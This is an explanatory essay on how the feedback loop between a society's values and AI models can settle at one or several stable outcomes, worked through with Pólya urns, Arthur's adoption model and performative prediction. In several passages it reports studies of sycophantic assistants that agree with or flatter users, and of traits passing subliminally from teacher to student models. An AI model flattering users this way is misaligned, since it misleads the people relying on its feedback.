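# Path dependence and multiple equilibria in the feedback between human values and AI models

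## What does it mean for a society and its AI models to settle on values together?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote and from people's judgements of the models' answers. Along with facts, they pick up views about what is fair, polite or worth wanting. The assistants then influence the people who ask them for advice, and some of what those people later write and prefer enters the training of later models. This cycle is called a value feedback loop.

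The feedback between a society's values and its AI models might eventually lead to the same values whatever happens along the way, in which case the effects of AI companies' early choices would fade. Or it might have several possible stable outcomes, so that an accident in the first few years could determine what the society values long afterwards. The tools for telling these cases apart come from ecology and economics. Ecologists have asked the same question about communities of plants and animals since the 1960s, and economists began asking it in the 1980s to explain why one technology wins out over another.

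### One question to follow

There are too many values to follow all at once, so we follow a single question. When someone shows you their work, such as a first short story or a business plan, is frank criticism or reassurance the better first response? Sensible people differ on this, and neither answer is a factual mistake. Let z be the share of people who favour frankness or, for a model, the share of its answers that open with the criticism. The two shares can differ, but using one z for both is a tolerable simplification as long as developers keep retraining models on what people write and prefer.

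A value profile is the share of a population, or of a model's answers, that takes each side on each of a set of value questions. A model's default is what it says or does on such a question unless instructed otherwise. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured something close to the default on frankness in GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. Without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one published test. Instructing it to put accuracy before agreement lowered the figure to 54.8%. Agreeing with an opinion is similar to reassuring someone about their work, though not quite the same.

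### How values go round the loop

Training text is the broadest route by which human values enter a model. Developers train a model to predict a huge body of writing, then usually fine-tune it on example answers of the kind they want. If most of the examples open with praise, the model's answers will tend to do the same. *Value Drifts* (2025), which traces models' stances through successive stages of training, reports that this fine-tuning sets a value profile that persists through the later stages.

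A model may also exaggerate the balance of values in its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of 10%, and trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on them. On the questions that the training covered, the models favoured whichever group had supplied more of the examples, and did so more strongly than the training set did. Most of this exaggeration disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. If frankness behaves like these survey answers, a training set with 30% frank examples could produce a model that is frank less than 30% of the time. It may not behave this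 way in commercial models, because the models in the study were small and the training sets were far tidier than anything a commercial developer uses.

People's values also reach models through ratings. Raters or ordinary users compare two answers to the same request, and developers train the model towards the one they prefer. Reassuring answers seem to have an edge in these comparisons, though probably a modest one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic assistant (one that flatters and agrees), a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. They were also more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.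 Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of their assistant. The accuracy-first version was rated less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the two openly flattering versions scored no better than the default.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) infers that if users prefer validation, developers have a commercial reason to supply it. Rating data only partly support this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of ratings and finds that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the widest margins were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Value Drifts* suggests that ratings may change a model's values only slightly because the preferred and rejected answers in widely used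 collections tend to express similar values, so the choice between them teaches the model little about values. When the researchers built pairs with a wide gap in values, training on them did override the model's earlier values.

Companies also write down principles for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. Guidance that told the assistant to name the main flaw first could immediately raise the model's z, whatever the raters liked. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) counts corporate design decisions among the sources of values that users take over without having chosen them. Naveed and Fain's experiment, which compared one model under four sets of instructions, gives a rough idea of how much written instructions can do. When they told the model to put agreement first, it agreed with users 89.5% of the time. They gave the instructions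 at the moment of use, which is not the same as training the model on them. Writing the principles is the least automatic part of the loop, because somebody has to decide what they are and can decide against the prevailing taste.

Finally, models learn from other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Liu and colleagues found that their teachers' political and religious leanings passed to students even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a stranger case, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers can come to love cats too. The effect is most consistent when teacher and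 student derive from the same model. A lean towards reassurance could presumably also pass between models this way, without any person expressing it again.

In the other half of the loop, models influence people. Someone who has often seen an assistant give reassurance before criticism may come to expect it, write that way to colleagues, and give a poor rating to an assistant that opens with the flaw. Those messages and ratings are material for training the next model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno discuss a strong form of this influence, which they call delegation, in which a person relies on a model's recommendation or framing in an important decision with little checking. They concede that most studies so far measure intentions and self-reported use, so nobody knows how common delegation is. But their account explains why filtering model-written text out of the training data would not break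 the loop, since the remaining text would still reflect models' influence on the people who wrote it.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask of the feedback loop between people and AI models, "What equilibrium will this dynamic process reach?" They hypothesize that the loop entrenches what users already believe, and they test this on simulations and records of real chats. They also name forces that work against this, such as people's own fact-checking and abilities that models acquire from sources other than humans. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe the same cycle mainly for recommenders, the systems that suggest posts, products and routes. They point out that researchers lack records of the full cycle, from what a system suggested to how people reacted to how the company then retrained it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving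 Social Norms* (2026) raises the worry that one person and a personal AI assistant can reinforce each other's current views.

### Where the loop can come to rest

We can think of the state of the loop as a ball on an uneven surface. The ball's position from left to right is z, which runs from 0, where nobody favours frankness, to 1, where everybody does. The slope under the ball shows which way the loop tends to move z. The ball has no momentum, so it rolls downhill and stops where the ground is level. Beisner et al. (2003) use this picture to explain how a lake or a fishery can have more than one stable condition, and it also works fairly well for values.

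A level spot is an equilibrium, a state that the process has no tendency to leave on average. Suppose there is one at z = 0.35. When 35% of the population favours frankness, models that learn from that population give answers that keep the share at 35%. In this sense the society and its models have settled together, though individuals may still change their minds in both directions as long as the changes cancel out.

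If the surface has a single hollow, with its lowest point at 0.35, the ball ends up there wherever it starts. If it has two hollows, with their lowest points at 0.15 and 0.85 and a ridge at 0.5, where the ball ends up depends on where it starts. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Each low point is an attractor, a stable equilibrium to which the process returns after a small disturbance. The top of the ridge is also an equilibrium, because it is level, but the slightest nudge sends the ball away from it for good. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process tends towards it. Here, the points to the left of the ridge form the basin of 0.15, and those to the right form the basin of 0.85.

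Path dependence means that the long-run outcome depends on the order and accidents of earlier events as well as on underlying conditions. A society that starts with frankness at z = 0.5, on the ridge between the two attractors, can go either way. If one large developer happens to recruit its raters among newspaper editors, who are used to blunt comments, z rises to 0.52 and then keeps climbing toward the higher attractor. If a widely shared story about a cruel chatbot comes first, z slips to 0.48 and then falls to 0.15. Had z started at 0.8, neither event would have made a lasting difference. Mathematicians study this build-up of chance with urn models, in which each draw changes the odds of the next. Frankness is one question among many, and ten independent questions with two attractors each would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different stable value profiles.

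Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it brings losses or requires many people to move together. At z = 0.15, a teacher who alone opens with criticism seems harsh, and a company whose assistant does so may lose customers to its rivals. Both might prefer a franker world and still have good reason not to go first. This is one explanation of why a society stays in such a state; another is that perhaps most people just like reassurance. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" in a stronger sense, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives become marginal or disappear, so a society with 15% on the other side would hardly qualify.

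Beisner et al. explain that a ball can leave its hollow because something pushes it or because something reshapes the surface. A year-long campaign for honest feedback would push the ball. A decision by developers to give users' ratings less weight in training would reshape the surface, and might eliminate one of the hollows. Whether something belongs to the ball or the surface depends partly on how quickly it changes. Guidelines that a company revises once in several years are part of the surface, but they would be part of the ball if the company revised them every month in response to user ratings.

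### Four claims that need separate evidence

The fear that a society could get stuck with the wrong values through AI combines four claims: the outcome depends on history, there are several stable outcomes, the outcome is hard to leave, and it is worse than another. Scholars combined similar claims before the AI debate. In the abstract of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) wrote in one sentence that random events can lock an economy into a path that may be inefficient, cannot be predicted from supply and demand, and is not easy to change. Pierson (2000) made a similar set of claims about politics in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*.

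*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) defines efficiency, flexibility, predictability and dependence on small events separately. It opens with an island where cars arrive before there is any rule about which side to drive on. One side gets ahead by chance, other drivers follow, and soon nobody can switch alone. The outcome depended on history, another stable outcome was possible, and the one that won is hard to leave, but driving on the left is not obviously worse than driving on the right.

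Dependence on history is easy to show in the short run but hard to show in the long run. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, illustrates the difference with early Stuart England, where men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat last determined who could hold it next, yet over a long period each man held it about equally often. Similarly, evidence that this year's models resemble last year's users would not show that the long-run z could have been different. To test that, researchers would want to start the same society several times, vary the early accidents and compare the outcomes. They can do this with small groups, but not with a country.

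To test for several stable outcomes, researchers could give a large group blunt assistants for a year, then give them back the ordinary ones. If z drifts back to where it was, either the push was too small or there is only one stable outcome, and the result does not distinguish between these. If z stays up, there may be a second stable outcome, or z may stay wherever the last push leaves it. A further, smaller push would distinguish between these, because z would return afterward only if the outcome were stable. If z stays wherever it is pushed, history matters a great deal even though there are no attractors. Conversely, there can be two stable outcomes with society so firmly settled in one that no likely accident would move it to the other.

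How hard an outcome is to leave depends on how large a change is needed and how many resources it would take. Even when there is only one equilibrium, the forces that pull a society back to it can be strong enough to defeat every campaign for change. Arthur calls a process flexible if an arbitrarily small change in the payoff from one option would alter anyone's later choices. The closest test for frankness would be for one developer to make its model slightly franker by default and see whether its users adapt or go elsewhere.

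The surface cannot show whether one outcome is worse than another, because a hollow's depth is unrelated to how good the outcome is. Judging that requires a named alternative and a standard, and different standards can give different verdicts. In a scripted test where users pressed Naveed and Fain's assistant to accept wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time and the default 59.6%. People still liked the accuracy-first version less. In a separate study, 198 people revised their own emails with the assistant's feedback, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. Someone who cares most about truth would call a society at z = 0.15 the worse one, but someone who cares about how people feel in the conversation might not. Economists have had the same problem with the QWERTY keyboard. It has clearly persisted, but they still dispute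 whether any rival layout was better.

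## How can early chance events fix a long-run outcome?

A Pólya urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. A ball is drawn at random and returned along with another of the same colour, and the process repeats. The mathematician George Pólya used the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things (Pemantle, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, 2007). Each draw makes its own colour slightly more likely next time, so the urn is a minimal model of increasing returns.

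To apply the urn model to frankness and reassurance, we can treat the urn as the record from which models learn. Each ball is one recorded piece of feedback on somebody's work, black if it opens with criticism and white if it opens with comfort. A draw is a model's answer to the next person who asks. That person picks up the model's style and uses it when giving feedback to someone else, which adds a ball of the same color to the urn. The share of black balls is z.

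At first z jumps about. The jumps shrink as the urn fills, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, and z eventually settles. It might settle near 0.23 in one run and near 0.81 in another. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Over three draws, the sequence frank, frank, reassuring has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The sequence reassuring, frank, frank has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12 because the numerators are the same in a different order. Each of the three sequences with exactly two frank draws has this probability, so the chance of two frank draws is 3/12, or 1/4. The chances of none, one and three are also 1/4 each. After n draws, every count of frank draws from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). As n grows, the possible shares of frank draws, which are evenly spaced, fill the range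 from 0 to 1.

Every run of the urn starts from the same conditions, so the difference between a run that ends at 0.23 and one that ends at 0.81 comes from what happens during the run. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, a short introduction to Arthur's 1989 article, separates path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions for this sort of reason.

### How soon the share settles

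Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how widely the runs scatter. After n draws the variance of z is n/(12(n + 2)), which approaches 1/12 as n grows. So after n draws the variance has reached a fraction n/(n + 2) of its long-run value, which is 80% after 8 draws and 98% after 98.

These percentages slightly overstate how final the early draws are. If the urn holds five balls of each colour after 8 draws, the final share still has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the expected value) of 15 percentage points. With fifty of each after 98 draws, it is 5 points. But the effect of forcing a single draw shrinks quickly. Forcing the first draw to be frank would raise the expected final share from 50% to 67%, while forcing the 99th, with fifty balls of each colour in the urn, would raise it by about half a point.

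"Early" here refers to how full the urn is rather than to the date. If an urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the final share of each colour has a standard deviation of only 3.5 percentage points, and half of the eventual variance takes 200 draws to appear. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a wider family of urns and similarly finds that if an appreciable fraction of the balls is in place before the process starts, its path is practically predictable. A new collection of ratings for a single assistant is close to the two-ball urn. All the feedback people have ever written down is closer to an urn with billions of balls, so luck alone would hardly change its proportions.

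### Arthur's adopters

The urn model involves no choices, so economists wanted to know whether chance could still decide the outcome when people choose sensibly. Alfred Marshall had noticed in 1890 that if success makes firms more competitive, the market goes to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but his theory could not determine which firm that would be. In *Increasing Returns*, Arthur recalls that he resolved this in the 1980s by treating the growth of a market as a process subject to random events.

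In the 1983 version, people arrive one at a time and each chooses between two options, A and B. Arthur assumes they are rational and know exactly what each option is worth at that moment. They keep what they choose and do not need to guess what later arrivals will do. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them get more from an option the more people have already adopted it.

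Arthur imagines an observer who knows all the payoffs and is missing only the order in which the two types arrive. He defines "historical small events" as whatever lies outside this observer's knowledge, so the events don't have to be random in themselves. Someone with a complete record of everyone's diary could predict the outcome, but no one has such a record.

Suppose people choose between two styles, frankness (A) and reassurance (B). Blunt people prefer A and gentle people prefer B. Each person gets a payoff of 10 from the style they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the style they choose. This bonus could arise because assistants get better at a style as they learn from more examples of it, or because listeners grow used to it. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

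| | Payoff from frankness (A) | Payoff from reassurance (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt person | 10 + 0.1 n_A | 8 + 0.1 n_B |
| Gentle person | 8 + 0.1 n_A | 10 + 0.1 n_B |

At first, everyone follows their own taste. The lead of frankness, n_A − n_B, goes up by one when a blunt person arrives and down by one when a gentle person does, so to an observer it looks like a random walk, the running score of a series of coin tosses. This continues until the lead is big enough to outweigh one group's taste. A gentle person starts with a preference of 2 points for reassurance, and each unit of lead takes away 0.1, so at a lead of 2/0.1 = 20 the two styles are worth the same to them. If ties go to the leader, gentle people choose frankness too from then on, and every arrival adds to the lead. Likewise, if reassurance gets 20 ahead, blunt people choose reassurance from then on.

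Arthur calls these two thresholds absorbing barriers. A fair random walk takes k² steps on average to get k steps from its starting point in either direction, so it reaches one of the barriers after about 400 adopters. It is equally likely to reach either one first.

The result depends less on chance if one type is more common than the other. If 52% of arrivals are blunt, the walk drifts towards frankness, but reassurance still wins about 17% of the time. If 55% are blunt, reassurance wins less than 2% of the time.

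The size of the gain from popularity makes an even bigger difference. With the majority still at 52%, raising the gain per adopter from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the barriers in to leads of 4. A handful of arrivals can then settle the outcome, and the minority taste wins 42% of the time. Lowering the gain to 0.01 moves the barriers out to leads of 200, which gives the small majority time to take effect, and the minority taste wins only about once in nine million runs. So we can infer little about whether accidents matter from the presence of increasing returns alone. We would also need to know how strong the returns are compared with people's own preferences, and nobody has measured this for values.

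The gain from popularity also has to continue for long enough. If popularity could never add more than 1.5 to the payoff, a gentle person would get at most 9.5 from frankness and at least 10 from reassurance, so they would never switch. Arthur notes that when the gains run out like this, both options can share the market indefinitely.

### Four properties, and where each comes from

Arthur calls a process predictable if an observer could write down a series of forecasts in advance whose error shrinks to zero as adoptions accumulate. With increasing returns, the observer knows that one style will take nearly the whole market and can calculate the odds, but cannot predict which one. Any forecast of the final share has a good chance of being badly wrong.

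A process is ergodic if different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to the same long-run share. The adoption model is non-ergodic because one order of arrivals leads to frankness and another, drawn from the same population, leads to reassurance. Non-ergodicity and unpredictability both require increasing returns and two types of people who arrive in an unknown order. If everyone were blunt, the first person would choose frankness, the second would have even more reason to, and the observer could forecast the result before anyone arrived.

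Inflexibility requires only increasing returns. When frankness leads by exactly 20 adopters, a tiny subsidy for reassurance would persuade the next gentle person to choose it. A hundred adopters later, the lead is 120 and frankness is worth 10 points more than reassurance to a gentle person, so the subsidy would have to exceed 10 to persuade a gentle person and 14 to persuade a blunt one. By then small changes don't affect anyone's choice, and frankness's advantage grows with each new adopter.

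The fourth property is possible inefficiency, which does not depend on chance. Arthur's test is whether adopters ever take a version of one option that is worth less than a version of the other that they left undeveloped. Suppose there is only one type of person, frankness starts at a value of 10 and gains 0.1 per adopter, and reassurance starts at 8 and gains 0.2. The first person chooses frankness, and so does everyone after. After fifty adoptions frankness is worth 15, whereas fifty adoptions of reassurance would have made it worth 18. Nobody made a mistake, but each person compared only what was available that day, and no one could pay the early adopters to develop reassurance.

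An accident can also lock in an outcome that is only slightly worse than the alternative. In the example with 52% blunt people, suppose reassurance prevails. Leaving aside the gains from popularity, the average payoff is 0.52 × 8 + 0.48 × 10 = 8.96. If frankness had prevailed, it would have been 9.04. The outcome depended on history and is hard to reverse, but it lowers the average payoff by less than one per cent.

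With constant returns, where popularity adds nothing, blunt people always choose frankness and gentle people always choose reassurance. The long-run shares therefore match the division of tastes, whether that is 50% each or 52% and 48%. After 10,000 arrivals from an evenly divided population, one option typically leads by about 100 adopters, which puts its share only half a percentage point above 50%. The order of arrivals has no lasting effect on the shares, and everyone has the option they like best. The process is still inflexible, because a tiny subsidy would not change anyone's choice.

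Diminishing returns produce an outcome that is predictable, ergodic, flexible and efficient. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites fill up. Values may work similarly. If almost everyone offers reassurance, a reader who will point out a manuscript's faults becomes worth seeking out. Suppose each person who adopts frankness or reassurance lowers that option's payoff for later adopters by 0.1. When frankness gets 20 adopters ahead, even blunt people start choosing reassurance, and the lead shrinks. The lead can never get much beyond 20, so after 10,000 adopters each option's share must be between about 49.9% and 50.1%.

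### People do not buy a value once and for all

Each of Arthur's adopters chooses a technology to replace worn-out machinery and "holds it thereafter". But someone can lose a taste for frankness after one painful review, or regain it after a friend's flattery loses them a job, and the same person gives feedback hundreds of times. It is therefore better to treat each adoption as one occasion on which someone gives feedback than as one person's settled choice.

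Freedom to reconsider would not by itself undo lock-in. At a lead of 120, a gentle person who reconsiders alone still finds frankness worth more. But when people can reconsider, the lead consists only of their current choices, so it would disappear at once if enough of them changed together. A factory full of the wrong machines, by contrast, would still have those machines after everyone changed their minds.

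A comment written in 2019 can remain in a model's training data long after its author has changed their mind, though developers can drop old material or give it less weight. In *On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics*, an introduction to urn models for economists, Dosi and Kaniovski (1994) warn that the "weight of history" in speculative financial markets may well be lower than their urn models imply. The same caution seems right for values.

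However, forgetting does not necessarily protect variety. Suppose the record has a fixed size, and each new ball replaces an old one picked at random. Then z keeps changing at random until every ball is the same colour, and the probability that this colour is black equals the share of black balls at the start. The plain Pólya urn settles at a value in between, such as 0.23 or 0.81, only because no ball ever leaves it.

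Popularity can attract people for different reasons. A machine gains from adoption because engineers improve it. The same may be partly true of an assistant's skill at criticism, but people also copy what is common because they take it as evidence of what is right, or because they don't want to seem odd. Dosi and Kaniovski point out that one rule, to ask several users and follow the majority, can describe either poorly informed people who play it safe or well-informed people who expect the popular technology to have improved more. The path of z is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether people end up better off.

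The analogy may be weakest on the size of the steps. In Arthur's model, each adopter counts for one, and nobody owns or promotes the technologies. An AI company, by contrast, sets a default that a great many people meet on the same day. In the worked example, a company that brought in twenty frank adopters at the start would fix the outcome immediately. Such a decision may be early and careless, but it is neither small nor a matter of chance. If defaults work like this, the random walk understates how much a few decisions could matter.

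### From Pólya's urn to q(z)

In the plain urn, every share of black balls is an equilibrium, but none is an attractor, so the share has no tendency to return to its old value after a disturbance. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls and 60 are black. The next ball added is black with probability 0.6, so the expected number of black balls is 60.6 out of 101, which is still 60%. The same calculation works for any other share. If someone adds 20 black balls, the share rises to 67%, and its expected value from then on is 67%. The share can settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, and where it settles depends only on the urn's history.

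A small change to the urn's rule can eliminate long-run path dependence. In a variant that Bernard Friedman studied in 1949, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a few of the other. Pemantle points out that even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only 1 of the other, the share of each colour always tends to one half, so the early draws don't affect the long-run share.

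This urn has only one resting place, but it approaches it so slowly that early accidents would be as good as permanent on any timescale that matters to a society. A theorem about the long run therefore cannot settle how much history matters over fifty years. If the share stands at 60%, the number of balls has to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰ before the expected share falls to 55%, which would take far more balls than there are atoms in the observable universe.

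The generalised urn covers all these cases. In this model, the chance of adding a black ball need not equal the present share of black balls. Instead, a function q(z), called the urn function, gives the probability that the next ball is black when the present share is z. Hill, Lane and Sudderth published the model in 1980. According to Franchini, Blum and Brennan discovered it independently in the same year, as did Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski in 1983.

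If the urn holds N balls, the expected change in z at the next step is

(q(z) − z)/(N + 1).

The share tends to rise where q(z) is greater than z and fall where q(z) is less than z, so it can settle only where q(z) = z. In Pólya's urn, every value of z meets this condition. For most other functions, only a few isolated points do, and some of these are stable, meaning they attract the share, while others repel it. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) reports that under these rules the share converges to one of the stable points. If there are several, early random fluctuations determine which one it reaches.

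A simple rule of behaviour is often enough to determine q. Suppose each person looks at three random pieces of feedback from the record and follows the majority. The chance that at least two of the three are frank is q(z) = 3z² − 2z³. At z = 0.6, q is 0.648, so new feedback is 64.8% frank and z rises. At z = 0.4, q is 0.352, so z falls. At z = 0.5, q is also 0.5, but Pemantle shows that the share cannot stay there, because random draws push it away from one half. The process then carries it further in the same direction, and it ends at 0 or 1.

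Because of the N + 1 in the formula, the share of black balls, z, changes more slowly as the urn fills. Franchini shows that the natural measure of time for this process is the logarithm of the number of balls, so each doubling counts as an equal stretch of time. Under the majority-of-three rule, an urn that starts with 1,000 balls, 60% of them black, will typically hold about 4,600 balls when z reaches 70% and about 43,000 when it reaches 90%. If models learned from an archive that only grew, a shift in values could take generations even if it were certain to happen.

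The urn function also differs from Arthur's adoption model because q depends on an option's share, whereas Arthur's adopters respond to its lead, the number of adopters by which it is ahead. A lead of 20 means a split of 60% to 40% among the first hundred adopters, but 50.1% to 49.9% among ten thousand. For values, the share seems more realistic, as nobody could notice twenty extra frank people in a city. The sudden switch at a barrier is also unrealistic, since people differ in how strongly they hold a preference. In a related market model, Kaniovski and Pflug give each adopter a random personal leaning, spread evenly over some range, so the probability of choosing A changes gradually with its market share.

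In the value feedback loop, q(z) has to cover everything that happens between the present record and the next piece of feedback: how a model's training reproduces the balance of its data, what users reward, the company's written principles, and what people would have said without any model. If models exaggerate the majority in their training data, as Liu and colleagues found for survey answers, that pushes q above z when z is above one half and below z when z is below one half, much as the majority rule does. People who make up their own minds push q in the opposite direction.

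Dosi and Kaniovski show that when a population mixes several rules, its urn function is the average of the rules' separate urn functions, weighted by how common each rule is. Suppose that half of all feedback comes from people who follow the majority of three, and the other half from people who ignore the record and are frank half the time. When the frank share z is 0.6, the mixture gives 0.5 × 0.648 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.574. This is below 0.6, so the share drifts back towards one half, whatever the first few draws were.

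## When does the loop have one resting point, and when several?

Suppose that people who follow the majority of three supply three quarters of all feedback instead of half, and that the rest still comes from people who ignore the record and are frank half the time. At z = 0.6 the mixture gives q = 0.75 × 0.648 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.611. This is slightly more than 0.6, so the frank share rises until z reaches about 0.79. From z = 0.4 it falls to about 0.21. The loop now has two attractors instead of one because more people follow the record, although nobody's own taste has changed. The change happens when followers supply two thirds of the feedback. Mori and Hisakado (2018) derive this threshold, and several others used below, in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*.

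### Counting the resting points

The loop can rest only where q(z) = z, so the easiest way to find the resting points is to plot q(z) against z and see where the curve meets the diagonal line q = z. The share z rises where the curve is above the diagonal and falls where it is below.

An equilibrium is therefore stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above as z increases. To the left of such a crossing, z rises towards it, and to the right, z falls back towards it. If the curve crosses from below, z moves away from the crossing on both sides, so the crossing is the boundary between two basins of attraction.

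For the loop to have two attractors, the curve must cross the diagonal from below at a boundary between them. The curve must therefore be steeper than the diagonal over some range, so that one extra percentage point of frankness in the record brings more than one extra point in new feedback. Without such a range, the loop has exactly one resting point, and it may still have only one with such a range, because the steep stretch may lie well away from the diagonal.

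Laruelle and Pagès (2018), in *Nonlinear Randomized Urn Models*, find a similar division in a family of urns where each colour's chance of being drawn depends on a weight calculated from its share. If each additional point of share adds less weight than the one before, the urn always has one equilibrium. If each adds more, the urn may have one attractor, or two with a repelling point between them. Suppose the weight is the square of the share, and some people do the opposite of what they draw from the record. The urn then has two attractors only if these contrarians are less than a quarter of the population.

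The threshold also depends on how much of the record each follower sees. In Mori and Hisakado's formula, it falls from 67% followers to 53% when followers look at five pieces of feedback instead of three, and to 41% when they look at nine. A larger sample shows more reliably which style is ahead, so followers respond more sharply to a small lead.

An AI model has seen far more than nine pieces. In the extreme case, it would always answer in whichever style is more common in its training data. Suppose that 30% of new feedback copies this model, and the rest comes from people who make up their own minds and are frank 60% of the time. If reassurance is ahead in the record, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of new feedback is frank, so reassurance stays ahead. If frankness is ahead, 42% + 30% = 72% is frank, so frankness stays ahead. The model can therefore keep reassurance ahead even though people who make up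 their own minds are more often frank, as long as more than one sixth of new feedback copies it. Real models are probably less extreme, especially if they reason before answering, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest.

### A model with two numbers

Mori and Hisakado study an urn function that separates the effect of popularity from everything else:

q(z) = (1 + tanh[J(2z − 1) + h])/2.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The reinforcement strength J is how strongly the present share influences the next choice, and it equals the slope of the curve at its steepest point. The independent pull h is how far other reasons favour frankness, and it is 0 when those reasons are balanced. If h is 0.5 and the record is evenly divided, 73% of new feedback is frank.

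With J = 0.8 and h = 0, the curve is never as steep as the diagonal, so the only attractor is at one half. If frankness reaches 60% of the record by chance, only 57.9% of new feedback is frank, so the share drifts back toward one half.

With J = 1.5 and h = 0, a 60% share produces 64.6% frank feedback. 50% is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable, and the stable equilibria are at about 7% and 93%. The population ends up overwhelmingly on one side even though it has no independent leaning.

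When h = 0, the threshold is J = 1. As J rises past 1, the two attractors move quickly away from one half, and at J = 1.1 they are near 0.25 and 0.75.

An independent pull makes a second attractor harder to sustain. With h = 0.5, the threshold rises to about J = 1.95, so at J = 1.5 there is only one attractor, at about 0.98, even though part of the curve is steeper than the diagonal. At J = 2.2 there are two, near 0.05 and 0.995, and the boundary between their basins is near 0.28. A society that starts at 35% frank would tend towards almost complete frankness, while one that starts at 20% would tend towards almost complete reassurance, though both have the same independent reasons to prefer frankness.

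| J | h | Attractors | Boundary between basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.07 and 0.93 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | none |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.995 | 0.28 |

The second attractor also appears differently when h is not 0. As J passes 1.95, it appears suddenly at about z = 0.15, far from the first. So a gradual increase in people's reliance on AI models could create a second possible outcome without visibly changing a society resting at the first.

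A fairly modest h can remove an attractor. At J = 1.5, the lower attractor disappears once h exceeds about 0.21, the value at which an evenly divided record produces 60% frank feedback. Restoring h to its earlier value might not return the society to its earlier state, an effect known as hysteresis.

When there are two attractors, the first few draws from an empty urn can have a large effect. Mori and Hisakado calculate it for h = 0.5 with J exactly at the threshold. A frank first draw, rather than a reassuring one, raises the chance of a frank draw about five million steps later by 66 percentage points. They estimate that about 60 of those points are permanent. As in Pólya's urn, a single draw would matter far less in a record that already held millions of pieces, unless z was almost exactly on the boundary.

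William Brock and Steven Durlauf derived the same equation for the resting points from individual choices in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001). In their model, each person weighs a shared reason for one option, a wish to conform to what they expect others to do, and a private reason that varies at random across the population. If expectations are correct, the average choice must satisfy the equation above with q(z) = z. J then measures the wish to conform relative to the variety of private reasons, so it can rise because people care more about fitting in or because their private reasons become more alike. AI models might plausibly cause either change. Brock and Durlauf's equation identifies only the possible resting points, while the urn model also describes how a society reaches one of them.

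### When retraining must lead to one place

Computer scientists have found a condition for a single resting point by studying what happens when a model changes the data its developers retrain it on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces would return the same model. Such a model is an equilibrium in the sense used here.

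Their theorem depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Strong convexity γ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upward around the best model, and smoothness β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model, because each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

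In the frankness example, suppose the model is a single number, the share of its answers that open with criticism, and training minimises the squared error. Then β and γ are equal, and the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that a change of one percentage point in the model's frankness must change people's feedback by less than one point. In Mori and Hisakado's model the largest possible response is J, so the condition is J < 1. Perdomo and colleagues' result therefore guarantees one resting point for any h when reinforcement is weak (J < 1). There can also be just one when the condition fails, as with J = 1.5 and h = 0.5.

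The theorem applies to large language models only by analogy, because a large neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that if any one of the three assumptions fails, retraining is not guaranteed to converge.

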